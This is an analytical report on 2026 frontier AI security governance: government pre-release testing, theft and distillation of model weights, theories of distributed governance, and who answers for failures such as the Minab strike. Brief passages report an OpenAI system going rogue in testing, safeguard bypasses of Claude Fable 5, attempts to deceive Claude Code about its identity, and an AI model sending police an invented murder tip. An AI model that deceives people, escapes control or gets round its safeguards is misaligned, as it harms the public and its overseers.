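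The NCSC used the result to tell organisations to reassess their defences. AISI now needs a harder test, because GPT-6.2 Astra scored 12 out of 12 and a better model could only match that score, perhaps faster and more cheaply. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

### How long the government gets

AISI had access to the pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13. Four days was enough for AISI to run a test it had already built, but would leave little time to design a new one if the model did something unexpected.

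In principle, the US government can have access for longer. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It tells agencies to develop classified tests of models' cyber capabilities, and the director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government choose together. In a restricted release like that of Mythos Preview, the government would see the model before any outside company did.

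The order sets a maximum of 30 days, so a developer that offered three would still comply. A draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The order also covers only cyber capabilities, so it would not apply to a model that was unusually good at designing biological viruses but not at hacking.

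The order states that this part does not authorise a mandatory licence for new models. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic's two newest models offline. A developer has to consider that when deciding whether to join a voluntary review, and the Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider how such action affects companies' willingness to comply.

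### The unpublished framework

The order left the details of the review to a framework that officials finished in August. On August 4 they discussed it at the White House with companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) reported that there was no plan to publish it. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* added that only participating companies would see the details. The framework was still secret on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

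Some of the arrangement leaked, and *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* reports that it excludes open-weight models and encourages companies to share their closed models as close to public release as possible. If so, the government may get those models much less than 30 days before release. Excluding open-weight models is also odd, because testing before release matters more when a developer cannot withdraw the model afterwards.

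Members of Congress were already unhappy. In July, Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, told Axios that there was "far too much confusion" about the vetting process, both for the country and for developers (*Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*, 2026). In August, Defense One reported that lawmakers had attacked the administration's "ad-hoc" strategy (Tucker, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, 2026). Meanwhile, the companies were proposing ways to keep their federal contracts.

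It is reasonable to keep the test questions secret, because a developer could train a model to do well or badly on them. That reason does not apply to the rest of the framework. Without revealing the questions, the government could disclose how long it gets to test a model, which companies take part and what happens when a model looks dangerous.

### What the law requires

Of the United States, Britain and the European Union, only the EU had a general law at the end of 2026 that both required developers to test their most capable models and let a regulator examine them.

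| Place | Required | Voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | No general duty to test a model or obtain a licence before release | Access for CAISI and the NSA; the August framework; the White House accord |
| California, and New York from January 2027 | Disclosure of what the most capable models can do | Access for government testers |
| European Union | Notification, testing, reduction of systemic risks and reports of serious incidents | Routine government testing before release |
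| Britain | No general duty to let the government test a model | Access for AISI |

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. The developer does the testing itself, but the Commission can demand access to a model and evaluate it, for example when the company's documents do not show whether it has complied. The Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin in August 2026, so there is hardly any record of their use yet.

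The main new commitments in the United States come from a White House accord on AI safety, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026). Trump called for "tremendous self-policing". Under a schedule the administration published in early December, each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due a month later. Stan notes that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish (*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026).

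Some lawmakers want legal duties instead. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) reported on two bills in July, after OpenAI disclosed that one of its systems had gone rogue during testing. One bill would let federal authorities halt a model. The other, from a bipartisan group, would require security audits by independent auditors accredited by the Commerce Department.

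### Can an invited tester be independent?

Voluntary cooperation has given governments more than a sceptic might have expected. Developers have provided unreleased models with the safeguards off, and they help testers get results that would be hard to get alone. A company compelled by law might provide only the model. AISI has published alarming results about a partner's product and disclosed an embarrassing incident in its own testing. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the American centre more money and support.

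But the developer still decides whether to invite the tester, which version to provide and for how long. AISI expects to test other companies' models on Zero Energy, but it has so far reported results only for OpenAI's, so nobody can yet use the test to compare them with Claude or Gemini. A tester also has reason to stay on good terms with a company whose next model it wants to see. There is no public evidence that this has softened AISI's findings. The Zero Energy result is weak evidence either way, because OpenAI agreed with it. If AISI reported, against a company's wishes, that the company's new model was too dangerous to release, that would be much better evidence of independence.

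A company's cooperation does not guarantee that testers find the important problems, either. AISI helped probe the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 before its launch in June, and within days the US government was acting on a report from Amazon researchers who had bypassed those safeguards. It is unclear whether AISI had missed that method or found it and thought it minor.

In the United States, the independence of assessments from the government is also a concern. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold for a covered model and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. The NSA also breaks into foreign networks, so it has its own uses for a model that is good at hacking. The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers'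 money, check the assessments and that cleared agencies keep the final decision.

That would make the judgements more trustworthy, but the centres would still see only the models that companies chose to submit. Only a legal right of access would change that, and using it would require a capable institution. The American centre, with $10 million and no permanent director, would struggle to use such a right against companies that can spend far more on a single training run.

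## Who protects AI models from theft by foreign states?

A government that steals a model can test it without the developer's permission and avoid the identity checks, classifiers and account bans that developers use to control who uses their models and how. Restricting a dangerous model to trusted partners achieves little if a hostile intelligence service can copy it from the developer's computers. Private companies rarely have to withstand foreign intelligence services on their own, so developers depend on the state for protection against them.

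### What a thief gets

RAND, an American research organisation, interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies, for a study of how to protect model weights (RAND, 2024). Training a leading model takes a great deal of computing power, data and skill, and the weights contain the result. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights needs only computers to run them and knowledge of the model's architecture, which they might be able to work out from the weights. The developer can't monitor or recall a stolen copy.

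By 2024 at least one leading model, and arguably two, had leaked irreversibly. RAND cites press reports about models from Meta and Mistral. Neither leak is known to have involved a foreign state.

Model weights are easier to guard than a developer's other secrets. They take up terabytes, so a large unauthorised copy is easier to notice, and few employees need to read the whole file. Know-how is much harder to contain. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* lists 44 ways to steal the techniques behind a model, and notes that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of them.

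A stolen model also gives the thief an advantage only until open-weight models catch up, which could happen within months. The most valuable targets are therefore models that are not yet on sale, like the ones that found the weaknesses in widely used cryptography in 2026. A state that stole such a model could use it to look for the same weaknesses.

### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without breaking into anything, by asking it a very large number of questions and training a different model on the answers. This is called distillation, and developers also use it legitimately, for example to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models.

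Stealing a model's weights gives the thief the complete original. Someone who distils a rival's model still needs chips, engineers and a model to train, and ends up with an imitation that is best at the kinds of task they asked about. Tighter data centre security, which helps protect the weights, does nothing against distillation because the copier is a customer. The developer has to pick the copier out from its other customers, much as it does a hacker.

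The best-documented accusation came on September 8, 2026, in a joint advisory from the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly sent their requests through resellers called "transfer stations", which bypass the developers' geographic restrictions and make the traffic hard to trace. When a developer blocked one route, software switched to another. MiniMax also tried to convince Claude Code that it was a MiniMax product.

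Two days later Anthropic published, as its own evidence, user requests that DeepSeek and Moonshot had forwarded to Claude. The evidence is strong because the requests contained private details from the Chinese companies' customers, which would be hard to explain any other way.

The agencies' account is less reliable in its details. They wrote that DeepSeek copied several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. They also counted GPT-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot distilled, although OpenAI offers that model as a free download. They claimed that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 went on sale on June 9, 2026, and was offline for most of that month. Government testers were already examining Kimi K3 in July, so unless Moonshot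 had earlier access, it could have used Fable 5 only late in the training.

None of the six companies appears to have answered these charges publicly. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reported that China threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models. That threat did not address whether the copying took place. The companies could argue that distillation is a normal technique and that breaking a supplier's terms of use is a contract matter. The agencies said the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the copying but did not accuse it of directing the campaigns.

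### RAND's five security levels

RAND's study defines five levels of security for model weights, each by the kind of attacker that a developer should be able to stop.

| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy opportunities |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking organisations |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those organisations |

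The gap between levels 4 and 5 is large. An intelligence service may try a standard attack on hundreds of companies, but it can spend years on a top-priority target and use techniques unknown outside the service. Even level 5 does not guarantee protection. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a proposed set of requirements for reaching that level, describes security that "could plausibly thwart" a top-priority operation.

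Belfield (2024) wrote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that no company was meeting level 3, and that companies might need help from their countries' intelligence and security agencies to reach levels 4 and 5. The paper does not assess companies individually, so its claim about level 3 is a well-informed judgement rather than a measurement.

### How secure the developers were in 2026

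More than two years after RAND defined the levels, the leading companies still seemed to be around level 3. On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported on security reviews that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below that level (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said they had not fully reached level 3. Reuters could not verify the Financial Times report.

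Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to Anthropic's internal systems, which is fair, since an outsider may miss good defences as easily as bad ones. But Anthropic's own August risk report supports the main finding. Faisal writes that the company treated sophisticated insiders and states that combine several new zero-days as "out of scope" for its current safeguards, and said that no frontier developer could stop them. Level 3 covers insiders, so a developer that leaves out sophisticated ones has only partly reached it.

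OpenAI told the Financial Times that it treats the protection of its technology, data and people "as a matter of national importance". Anthropic has been more specific in a public list of safety goals, last updated in October. It hopes to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", but says it cannot promise a particular level of effectiveness against future attackers. It also aims to harden its internal systems substantially by July 1, 2027. Anthropic thinks that its models could, as soon as early 2027, do the work of large teams of top researchers in fields such as weapons development. It expects to have met most of its goals by then, but in that case the July deadline for hardening its systems would come months too late.

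Two incidents in 2026 involved attackers far weaker than a state. In one, a few contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get an API key, which they used to reach Claude Mythos Preview and other models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that nobody took any weights, and that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it from an outside tip. But by then the access had lasted several weeks.

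Three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of Claude, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*. They were taking part in a bug-hunting programme, according to Rao (2026), in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*, so this was a friendly test. Getting into a company's systems also falls far short of copying its model weights. Still, an intelligence service could assign far more than three people to an attack.

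### What a company cannot do alone

AI developers have begun to adopt the security practices of intelligence agencies. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and put parts of its offices behind turnstiles. Anthropic has recruited former intelligence staff to watch for risks among its own employees. Companies can pay for experienced staff and better physical security, but not for some of what a government has.

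A company can see attacks on its own network, while an intelligence agency may know what a foreign service plans to steal and which tools it has prepared. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on the views of more than 20 experts and leaders from industry, government and elsewhere, concluded that developers face state threats beyond what any single company can handle. It calls for governments to share classified threat intelligence with developers.

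They also want personnel vetting designed for people with access to sensitive AI. Anthropic told investors before its share offering that applicants with false identities had targeted it and that it expected more. It also warned that state-backed actors might pressure its existing employees. An employer can check a degree and call a former manager, but it cannot lawfully search intelligence files for an applicant's contacts with a foreign intelligence service.

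Some defences also bring no commercial return. A customer who wants help with a spreadsheet will not pay extra for protection against a top-priority attack by a foreign state, and much of the harm from a theft would fall on people who never dealt with the company. Gekker and colleagues therefore propose public investment. Three of them work for Irregular, a security firm that sells to AI developers. Their disclosure lists public-private investment, but not intelligence sharing or vetting, among the recommendations that could bring the firm business. RAND had independent reviewers check the paper for bias.

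The experts' top priority was a national strategy to deter foreign states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems. Only a government can credibly threaten sanctions or retaliation.

### What the US government provides

The government already shares some intelligence. In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and the FBI told developers which patterns to look for, such as new accounts that immediately run at maximum usage, and urged them to share what they find with each other and with cloud companies. They also suggested subtly changing the answers given to suspected copiers. That could spoil a rival's training data, but a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers without knowing it.

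A public advisory cannot contain the most sensitive warnings, because the accused companies can read it too. Developers can receive some of these warnings privately. The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with four developers allow briefings on threats, and Anthropic has held a top secret facility clearance. It is not publicly known whether agencies use these channels to warn a company about a specific plan to steal its weights.

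Security clearances are for people who do classified work, so government vetting misses many of the researchers who handle a commercial model's weights. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) recommends giving developers more access to the government's vetting programmes and to its penetration testers, who break into systems to find weaknesses. No US programme is publicly known to pay for protecting commercial model weights.

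This kind of help requires the company and the government to trust each other. The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, warned about the copying of Claude in the same month that the Pentagon was removing Claude from its systems as a supply chain risk. A company that asks for help has to reveal its weaknesses, and it may reveal less to a government that could use the information against it in a contract dispute.

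### Should the law require more?

Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks developers could do much more and that the law should require them to. Mitch and colleagues compared several ways of raising standards, using lessons from seven security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They expect the greatest security from an act of Congress that sets standards for every developer of high-risk models and enforces them with inspections and penalties. Such an act would also place the heaviest burden on industry.

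The milder options have gaps. The government could demand good security only from developers that want federal business, but a company that the Pentagon has excluded would have less reason to comply, even if its models are valuable to spies. An industry body could certify its own members, but it might keep its standards low to attract them. Purely voluntary cooperation would cost the least but leave security uneven.

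The burden on small firms is the easiest to limit. Anthropic (2026) has proposed rules that would apply only to companies spending more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development, which would exempt almost every start-up. A smaller company could still build a dangerous model as training gets cheaper, and Anthropic suggests that a threshold based on what a model can do may eventually make sense.

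Hiring is harder because strict vetting takes time and US security clearances are normally open only to citizens, while the developers recruit from all over the world. The export order of June 2026, which for a time covered Anthropic's foreign employees, showed that a rule based on nationality can be too broad. A better rule would require vetting only for people who can copy the weights. RAND observes that most work does not require reading the full weights file, which suggests that a company could keep this group small.

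The effect of stronger security on research speed is the least certain. The strongest protection would keep the weights on a network with no outside connection, but customers need to reach a model over the internet, and researchers constantly move code and data around. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes, without matching physical security, to measure how much such networks would slow its work. It also planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It has not published the measurements.

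Competition discourages a company from accepting that burden alone. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a blog commentary by thezvi, reports that Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry include RAND's level 4. But Anthropic wrote in February that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The best argument for a legal requirement is that it would slow all the American developers together. Chinese developers would not have to follow it, but an American lead is worth little if a foreign state can steal the model that provides it.

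No developer has achieved level 5, so a law requiring it immediately would be unrealistic. Level 3 is a more realistic requirement for now, since the largest developers are already close to it and can afford the remaining measures. Levels 4 and 5 would need a later deadline, and a government that set one would have to provide the intelligence and vetting that companies cannot get themselves. Belfield proposes that the United States, its allies and the companies share the work of securing models through a joint project, which would take years to set up.

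## What is distributed security governance, and does it fit the evidence?

Protecting model weights takes engineers, whom the companies employ, and intelligence about foreign spies, which only governments have. "Distributed security governance" is a name for arrangements like this, in which several public and private bodies make and enforce security decisions and none of them controls the whole. No single author is known to have coined the phrase. *Changes in Governance* (Burris, Kempa and Shearing, 2008) used a similar term, "distributed governance", for a system in which many different kinds of actor hold governing power. It reported fairly wide agreement among scholars that this system had replaced state-centred governance.

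They also warned that "governance" could come to mean "all things to all people". "Distributed" has the same weakness, since almost any large undertaking involves several organisations. The word is informative only if some undertakings do not qualify. A reasonable test is whether one body can decide alone and the others cannot stop it. If so, control is not distributed, however many organisations take part.

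### Where the parts of the idea come from

Krahmann's *Conceptualizing Security Governance* (2003) describes how governments in Europe and North America cut defence budgets, sold off arms factories, and increasingly relied on charities and private security companies after the Cold War. Krahmann used "government" to mean political control by a centralised state, and "governance" to mean public and private actors coordinating their interests through binding decisions "in the absence of a central political authority".

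Krahmann compared government and governance along seven dimensions: geographical scope, functions, resources, interests, norms, decision-making and policy implementation. Each can be more centralised or more fragmented, and one can fragment while others stay centralised. Krahmann did not question that states remained central, and admitted that it was hard to say how many dimensions had to fragment before government became governance.

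In frontier AI, resources are very fragmented, because companies have the models while governments have secret intelligence and legal powers. How policy is implemented is harder to classify. Krahmann expected compliance under governance to be voluntary, which describes the British and American testing agreements well but not the export order of June 2026, which left Anthropic no choice. The United States does have a central political authority, which usually negotiates over frontier AI but can impose orders within hours.

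Scott Burris, Peter Drahos and Clifford Shearing set out a more radical theory, "nodal governance", in 2005. It grew largely out of criminology, where Shearing had co-written a 1984 study of how Disney World governs security on its own grounds. In *A nodal perspective of governance*, Holley and Shearing explain that a node is a place where people bring together knowledge and resources to influence events. It might be a ministry, a company, a street gang or one part of any of these. The theory doesn't assume that any node has priority, so researchers have to find out who governs in each case. They look at how the people in a node think about its goal, what methods and resources they have, and which institutions let them put these to use. They also look at how one node "enrols" another, which means gaining the use of its abilities.

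The nuclear classifier that Anthropic built with the National Nuclear Security Administration is a good example of enrolment.

Critics think nodal theorists focus too much on these horizontal partnerships and too little on hierarchy. Holley and Shearing report the complaint that the theorists treat states as "idiots", and the argument that a state is more than one node among many because it has symbolic power and can regulate the others. Drahos partly answered this with the idea of "superstructural nodes", which act as command centres for a network. The critics are largely right about American AI, because no company could have done to the Commerce Department what the department did to Anthropic.

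A third source is research on everyday commercial security. Abrahamsen and Williams (2009), in *Security Beyond the State*, shifted attention from mercenaries to more ordinary businesses, such as those that guard people and property. Their later book of the same name examined Kenya, Nigeria, Sierra Leone and South Africa. There they found "global security assemblages", combinations of public and private, local and foreign bodies that do not fit neatly under any of those labels. Private security can also rearrange what a state does, so they did not conclude that states were simply losing power.

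Their work adds the question of who gets protection, which Anthropic faced when it chose the first users of Claude Mythos Preview, all American organisations. Abrahamsen also argues that private security companies have real authority, defined as "the right and ability legitimately to speak and act". Anthropic clearly had the ability to decide who got the model, and its critics disputed only its right to do so.

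In *The Market for Force* (2005), Deborah Avant asked who controls force once governments buy it from companies. She separated functional control (whether the force is capable), political control (who decides how to use it) and social control (whether its use fits wider values). A government can gain one kind of control while losing another. Claude gave the Pentagon more functional control by adding capability, and the Pentagon and Anthropic then fought over political control. Anthropic's objection to mass surveillance is mostly about social control.

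These writers disagree about the starting point. Krahmann described a movement away from the centralised state, at least in Europe and North America, while nodal theorists think the state was never all-powerful. Avant's question is the most useful one for AI because it still has an answer when everybody agrees that several bodies are involved.

### Companies as a check on the state

Legal scholars came to the subject through disputes over electronic surveillance. Cooperation between technology companies and the US government increased after the September 11 attacks in 2001 and declined after Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013. Kris notes that companies then resisted demands for data and encrypted messages so that outsiders could not read them. Some companies refused to sell facial recognition to police and security agencies.

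Alan Rozenshtein called companies like Apple and Google "surveillance intermediaries" in a 2018 article. Governments need data that these companies hold, so the companies can slow surveillance down by insisting on formal legal process, going to court, or designing a product so that even its maker cannot read what is on it.

"Digital Switzerlands", a 2019 article by Kristen Eichensehr, critically examines two grander claims. The first, which gave the article its name, is the industry's own suggestion that technology companies should be neutral, like Switzerland. The second is that the companies are the equals of governments, not their subordinates. Any two of the three parties (companies, governments and users) may side against the third, and a company trying to stay neutral may fail to defend its users.

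Kris finds that this literature generally presents companies as potentially benign counterweights to state surveillance. Kris is more sceptical, because companies do not answer to voters. LaForge (2025) makes the same objection in *Big Tech's Foreign Policy Takeover*, arguing that elections and oversight constrain officials, but nothing similar constrains Elon Musk or Mark Zuckerberg, who have near-absolute control over their firms.

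Neither legal theory applies easily to frontier AI. Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance of Americans resembles what a surveillance intermediary does, but an intermediary has power because the state has to ask it for something. On a classified network, the Pentagon already has both the data and a copy of the model, so it doesn't have to ask. Neutrality fits even worse, because Anthropic refuses to serve companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party, and when Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in widely used cryptography, they told the US government first.

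### Kris's two trends

Kris describes two movements in opposite directions. In the first, companies limit what states do. They in effect regulate the state by supplying, withholding or attaching conditions to things it needs, which reverses the older worry that businesses would capture their regulators. Kris also distinguishes this from ordinary outsourcing, because although soldiers may still fire the missile, a private algorithm on a commercial cloud helps choose the target.

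In the second trend, states dominate companies. Britain and the United States have changed their procurement rules, with the British emphasising "through-life support" and the Americans "any lawful use". The US government has also reportedly taken shares of companies' revenue and equity stakes in important firms. Kris thinks this brings the United States much closer to state capitalism than most observers would have predicted ten years ago. The danger extends beyond defence because the same companies run much of private life, so a government that makes these companies comply also gains influence over news, entertainment and markets.

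Kris sees no reason to expect the trends to cancel out. The Anthropic dispute supports this view, since the company's refusal led to punishment rather than a balance between the two sides.

Both trends involve conflict, but most dealings between AI developers and governments do not. Singh and Reuel sort these dealings into four kinds, by whether a company or a state acts and whether it strengthens or weakens the other. Kris's trends cover the two kinds in which one weakens the other. In the other two, companies strengthen states (as OpenAI does when it gives British testers an unreleased model) or states strengthen companies (as the NSA does when it warns developers about copying). Conflicts are easier to study because they end up in court, where the documents become public. Cooperation on classified work usually leaves no public record, so it is probably more common than the evidence suggests.

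### A technopolar world, or states as gatekeepers?

The political scientist Ian Bremmer has argued since 2021 that large technology companies are geopolitical actors in their own right. *The AI power paradox* (Bremmer and Suleyman, 2023) applied this argument to AI. It described an emerging "technopolar" order, in which technology companies have the kind of power in their domains that only states used to have. It predicted that a handful of private businesses would largely determine AI's course for at least the next few years, whatever policymakers in Brussels or Washington did. Mustafa Suleyman was running an AI developer at the time, and the article recommended inviting such companies to international summits and making them parties to agreements.

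The prediction has done well on what models can do but badly on who may use them. Companies have decided what to train and when, and Anthropic's delay in November 2026 was its own choice. But one letter from the commerce secretary took two models offline everywhere, and OpenAI acted without an order. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Fried, 2026) reports that the administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, and that at first only approved partners had access.

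Fried concludes that Washington now treats frontier models as strategic assets under sovereign authority. That goes slightly too far, because Fried says the executive order of June 2026 requires developers to give the government early access, but under the order, early access is voluntary.

Daugirdas's *States as Gatekeepers in Global Governance* (2026) argues against the idea that corporations are becoming the new sovereigns. This is a descriptive claim about who makes the decisions. States let private actors into global governance and can remove them, and a period of growing private influence often ends with states reasserting themselves. The International Accounting Standards Board, for example, began as a private body set up by accountants' associations. By 2010, more than a hundred countries had adopted its standards. Critics then objected that it answered to too narrow a group, and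 it became a public-private hybrid with a monitoring board under state control. Daugirdas sees the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as another sign that governments do not intend to give up policymaking.

Most of Daugirdas's evidence comes from international organisations, which limits the comparison with AI companies. International organisations belong to their member states, which can therefore decide who attends, whereas no state owns the leading AI models. A state acting as gatekeeper can exclude a company but cannot itself provide what the company would have supplied. The Pentagon could exclude Anthropic but then had to find a replacement, and it never tested whether it could carry out its threat to make the company supply Claude on the government's terms.

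The gatekeeper view is therefore stronger when a state tries to stop a company than when it tries to make one cooperate, and it holds mainly for states with legal power over the company. France could have banned Fable 5, but it could not have kept the model available in June.

Whether companies have power is also a separate question from whether they should have it. In an encyclical of May 2026, which Fried discusses, Pope Leo XIV rejected "the assumption that technical power automatically confers the right to govern". The technopolar argument is compatible with that view. Bremmer and Suleyman say that technology companies may lack the legitimacy that comes from democracy or a social contract, but they want the companies involved in making rules because they think rules made without them would fail.

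### China

Bremmer and Suleyman saw China as the one likely exception to the technopolar order, because it has integrated its technology companies into the state. Daugirdas gives two examples. In 2018 China passed laws encouraging its companies to take part in international standard-setting, and by 2021 it held more than 30 percent of the leadership positions in the technical committees of the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. Also in 2021, the government cracked down on the country's digital platforms, which wiped a trillion dollars off the value of Chinese technology companies. The writer Dan Wang, whom Daugirdas quotes, saw the crackdown partly as technocratic regulation and partly as an effort to "crush a power center".

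Chinese companies can therefore be rich, innovative and influential abroad as long as the party-state does not regard them as rivals. After a public argument, a judge set aside one of the US government's two designations of Anthropic. A Chinese developer that refused its army's terms could hardly expect the same. The US government has borrowed some methods of state capitalism, but American companies can still sue it and win. Fried likewise warns against overstating the resemblance between the two systems, because their legal foundations and institutions differ.

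Even a state that can direct a company may not know what the company is doing. Some of the requests that DeepSeek and Moonshot forwarded to Claude came from a user with probable military connections, and Beijing seems unlikely to have wanted an American company to receive them. The party-state also cannot recall an open-weight model once foreigners have downloaded it.

### Four security functions compared

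The table applies the test to American and European practice at the end of 2026.

| Function | Who acts | Who sets the limits | Who can overrule | Who answers to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policing misuse | Developers' investigators, sometimes with tips from other companies | The developer's usage policy; for nuclear questions, also a government list of warning signs | No outside body routinely reviews bans, though legislatures could change the rules | The company, in reports whose contents it chooses |
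| Disclosing flaws | Developers find flaws and software makers fix them | The developer chooses who may use its model; in December 2026 two developers consulted the US government on what to disclose | The US government, if it has the legal power it claimed in June 2026 | Officials, for the government's part; nobody elected, for the choice of a developer's partners |
| Supplying the military | Armed forces, with models from several developers and software from Palantir | Contracts, increasingly for "any lawful use", and refusals trained into the model | The Pentagon can exclude a supplier, and courts can review that; a developer can withhold its next model | Elected leaders and commanders, though much of the evidence is secret |
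| Testing models | Developers, and government institutes at their invitation | The developer chooses which version to provide; the NSA's director decides which models the US review covers | The European Commission can demand access; Britain has no general power to do so | Developers and government testers, but the American centre has stopped publishing results |

"Distributed" fits the cryptography disclosure best. The companies had the findings and the government had the replacement standard, so neither could have protected the public alone. The term also fits the nuclear classifier, at least while Anthropic and the government were building it. Once it was running, Anthropic decided what to do about flagged conversations.

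The rest of misuse policing fits less well. Companies exchange information with each other and with governments. Mueller, Schmidt and Kuerbis studied similar cooperation against Conficker, a large network of hijacked computers, in *Internet security and networked governance in international relations*. They define networked governance as a voluntary system in which actors who depend on each other can choose "collaboration or unilateral action". The exchange of tips matches this definition, but companies decide unilaterally to ban users, and it makes little difference to the person who loses access that the tip came from WhatsApp.

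AI companies and governments share the work of testing models more than they share control. Britain's AISI, for example, can publish an alarming result, which gives it influence but not a veto.

### Ownership and jurisdiction

Who owns the machine can show which party is stronger. *Patching security governance* makes this argument about cybersecurity in general, placing control "first and foremost in ownership" and not in the debates between states and international forums. The argument works well for military AI, where OpenAI's cloud deployment leaves it more control than Anthropic had over the copies it handed over. The table lists both cases under "military supply", so calling that whole row "distributed" would hide this difference.

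Ownership does not explain the June cutoff. Anthropic controlled the service but had to shut it down because the US government had authority over the company. Owners seem to control a service from day to day, while the state with jurisdiction over them prevails in an open conflict. That state's authority has limits too, since Judge Lin stopped the government from enforcing its broadest measures against Anthropic. In the United States, a court may therefore make the final decision, though usually months after the event.

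The word also conveys little about how a state uses its power. A research project at LMU Munich uses finer categories, sorting states by whether politicians or experts hold authority and whether the state relies mainly on rules or on its own capacities. Hegseth's "any lawful use" clause would be a case of politicians setting rules, which the project calls the "managing" type. AISI, with its own experts and test networks, is closer to the "technocratic" type. Both governments depend on private developers, but Britain has built the skill to examine a model, while the Pentagon has mainly tried to remove the developers' conditions.

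The description is most misleading for countries outside the United States. The French government's advisory council on AI called the June suspension of Anthropic's models "the materialization of the kill switch". Control was divided between Anthropic and the Commerce Department, but neither answered to French voters, and France could not overrule either.

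## Who answers for failures, and what would make the arrangement accountable?

When companies and governments share a security function, people need to know which of them to hold responsible if it fails. Two failures in 2026 showed how difficult this can be. A US missile strike hit a school in Iran during a war in which the military used commercial AI to help choose targets, and an AI model sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about a murder. The harm was vastly different, but in both cases only one side had the evidence. The US government had the evidence about the strike, and the AI developer could not see it. The Philadelphia police did not know there was anything to look for, because the evidence about the tip was with the model's developer.

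### The strike on a school in Minab

On February 28, the first day of the war, a US strike hit an elementary school in the town of Minab. *Провал разведки и технологий* (Калинин, 2026) cites Bloomberg's finding that the strike killed at least 123 children. A United Nations mission counted 157 total deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*.

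The best public account of what caused the strike on the Iranian school comes from Bloomberg, which cited officials involved in an internal Pentagon review. They blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. An article in an openly partisan newsletter, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), went further in its headline, which names only AI as the cause. The Pentagon itself has published no finding.

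The main dispute is over the role of AI. Bloomberg reported that the Maven Smart System had recommended the site. Palantir, which owns Maven, said there was no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. All three accounts could be right, because software that draws on old records can propose a target that should no longer be on the list, and an officer can approve it without noticing. The public does not know how long anyone spent checking this target.

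Claude was one of several programs running in Maven, so a recommendation from Maven did not necessarily come from Claude. In June, Amodei told Bloomberg that he did not know what role Claude had played in the strike. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*, reports that Amodei called the strike "a really terrible thing to happen" but said this kind of use did not violate Anthropic's policies, because a human makes the final decision.

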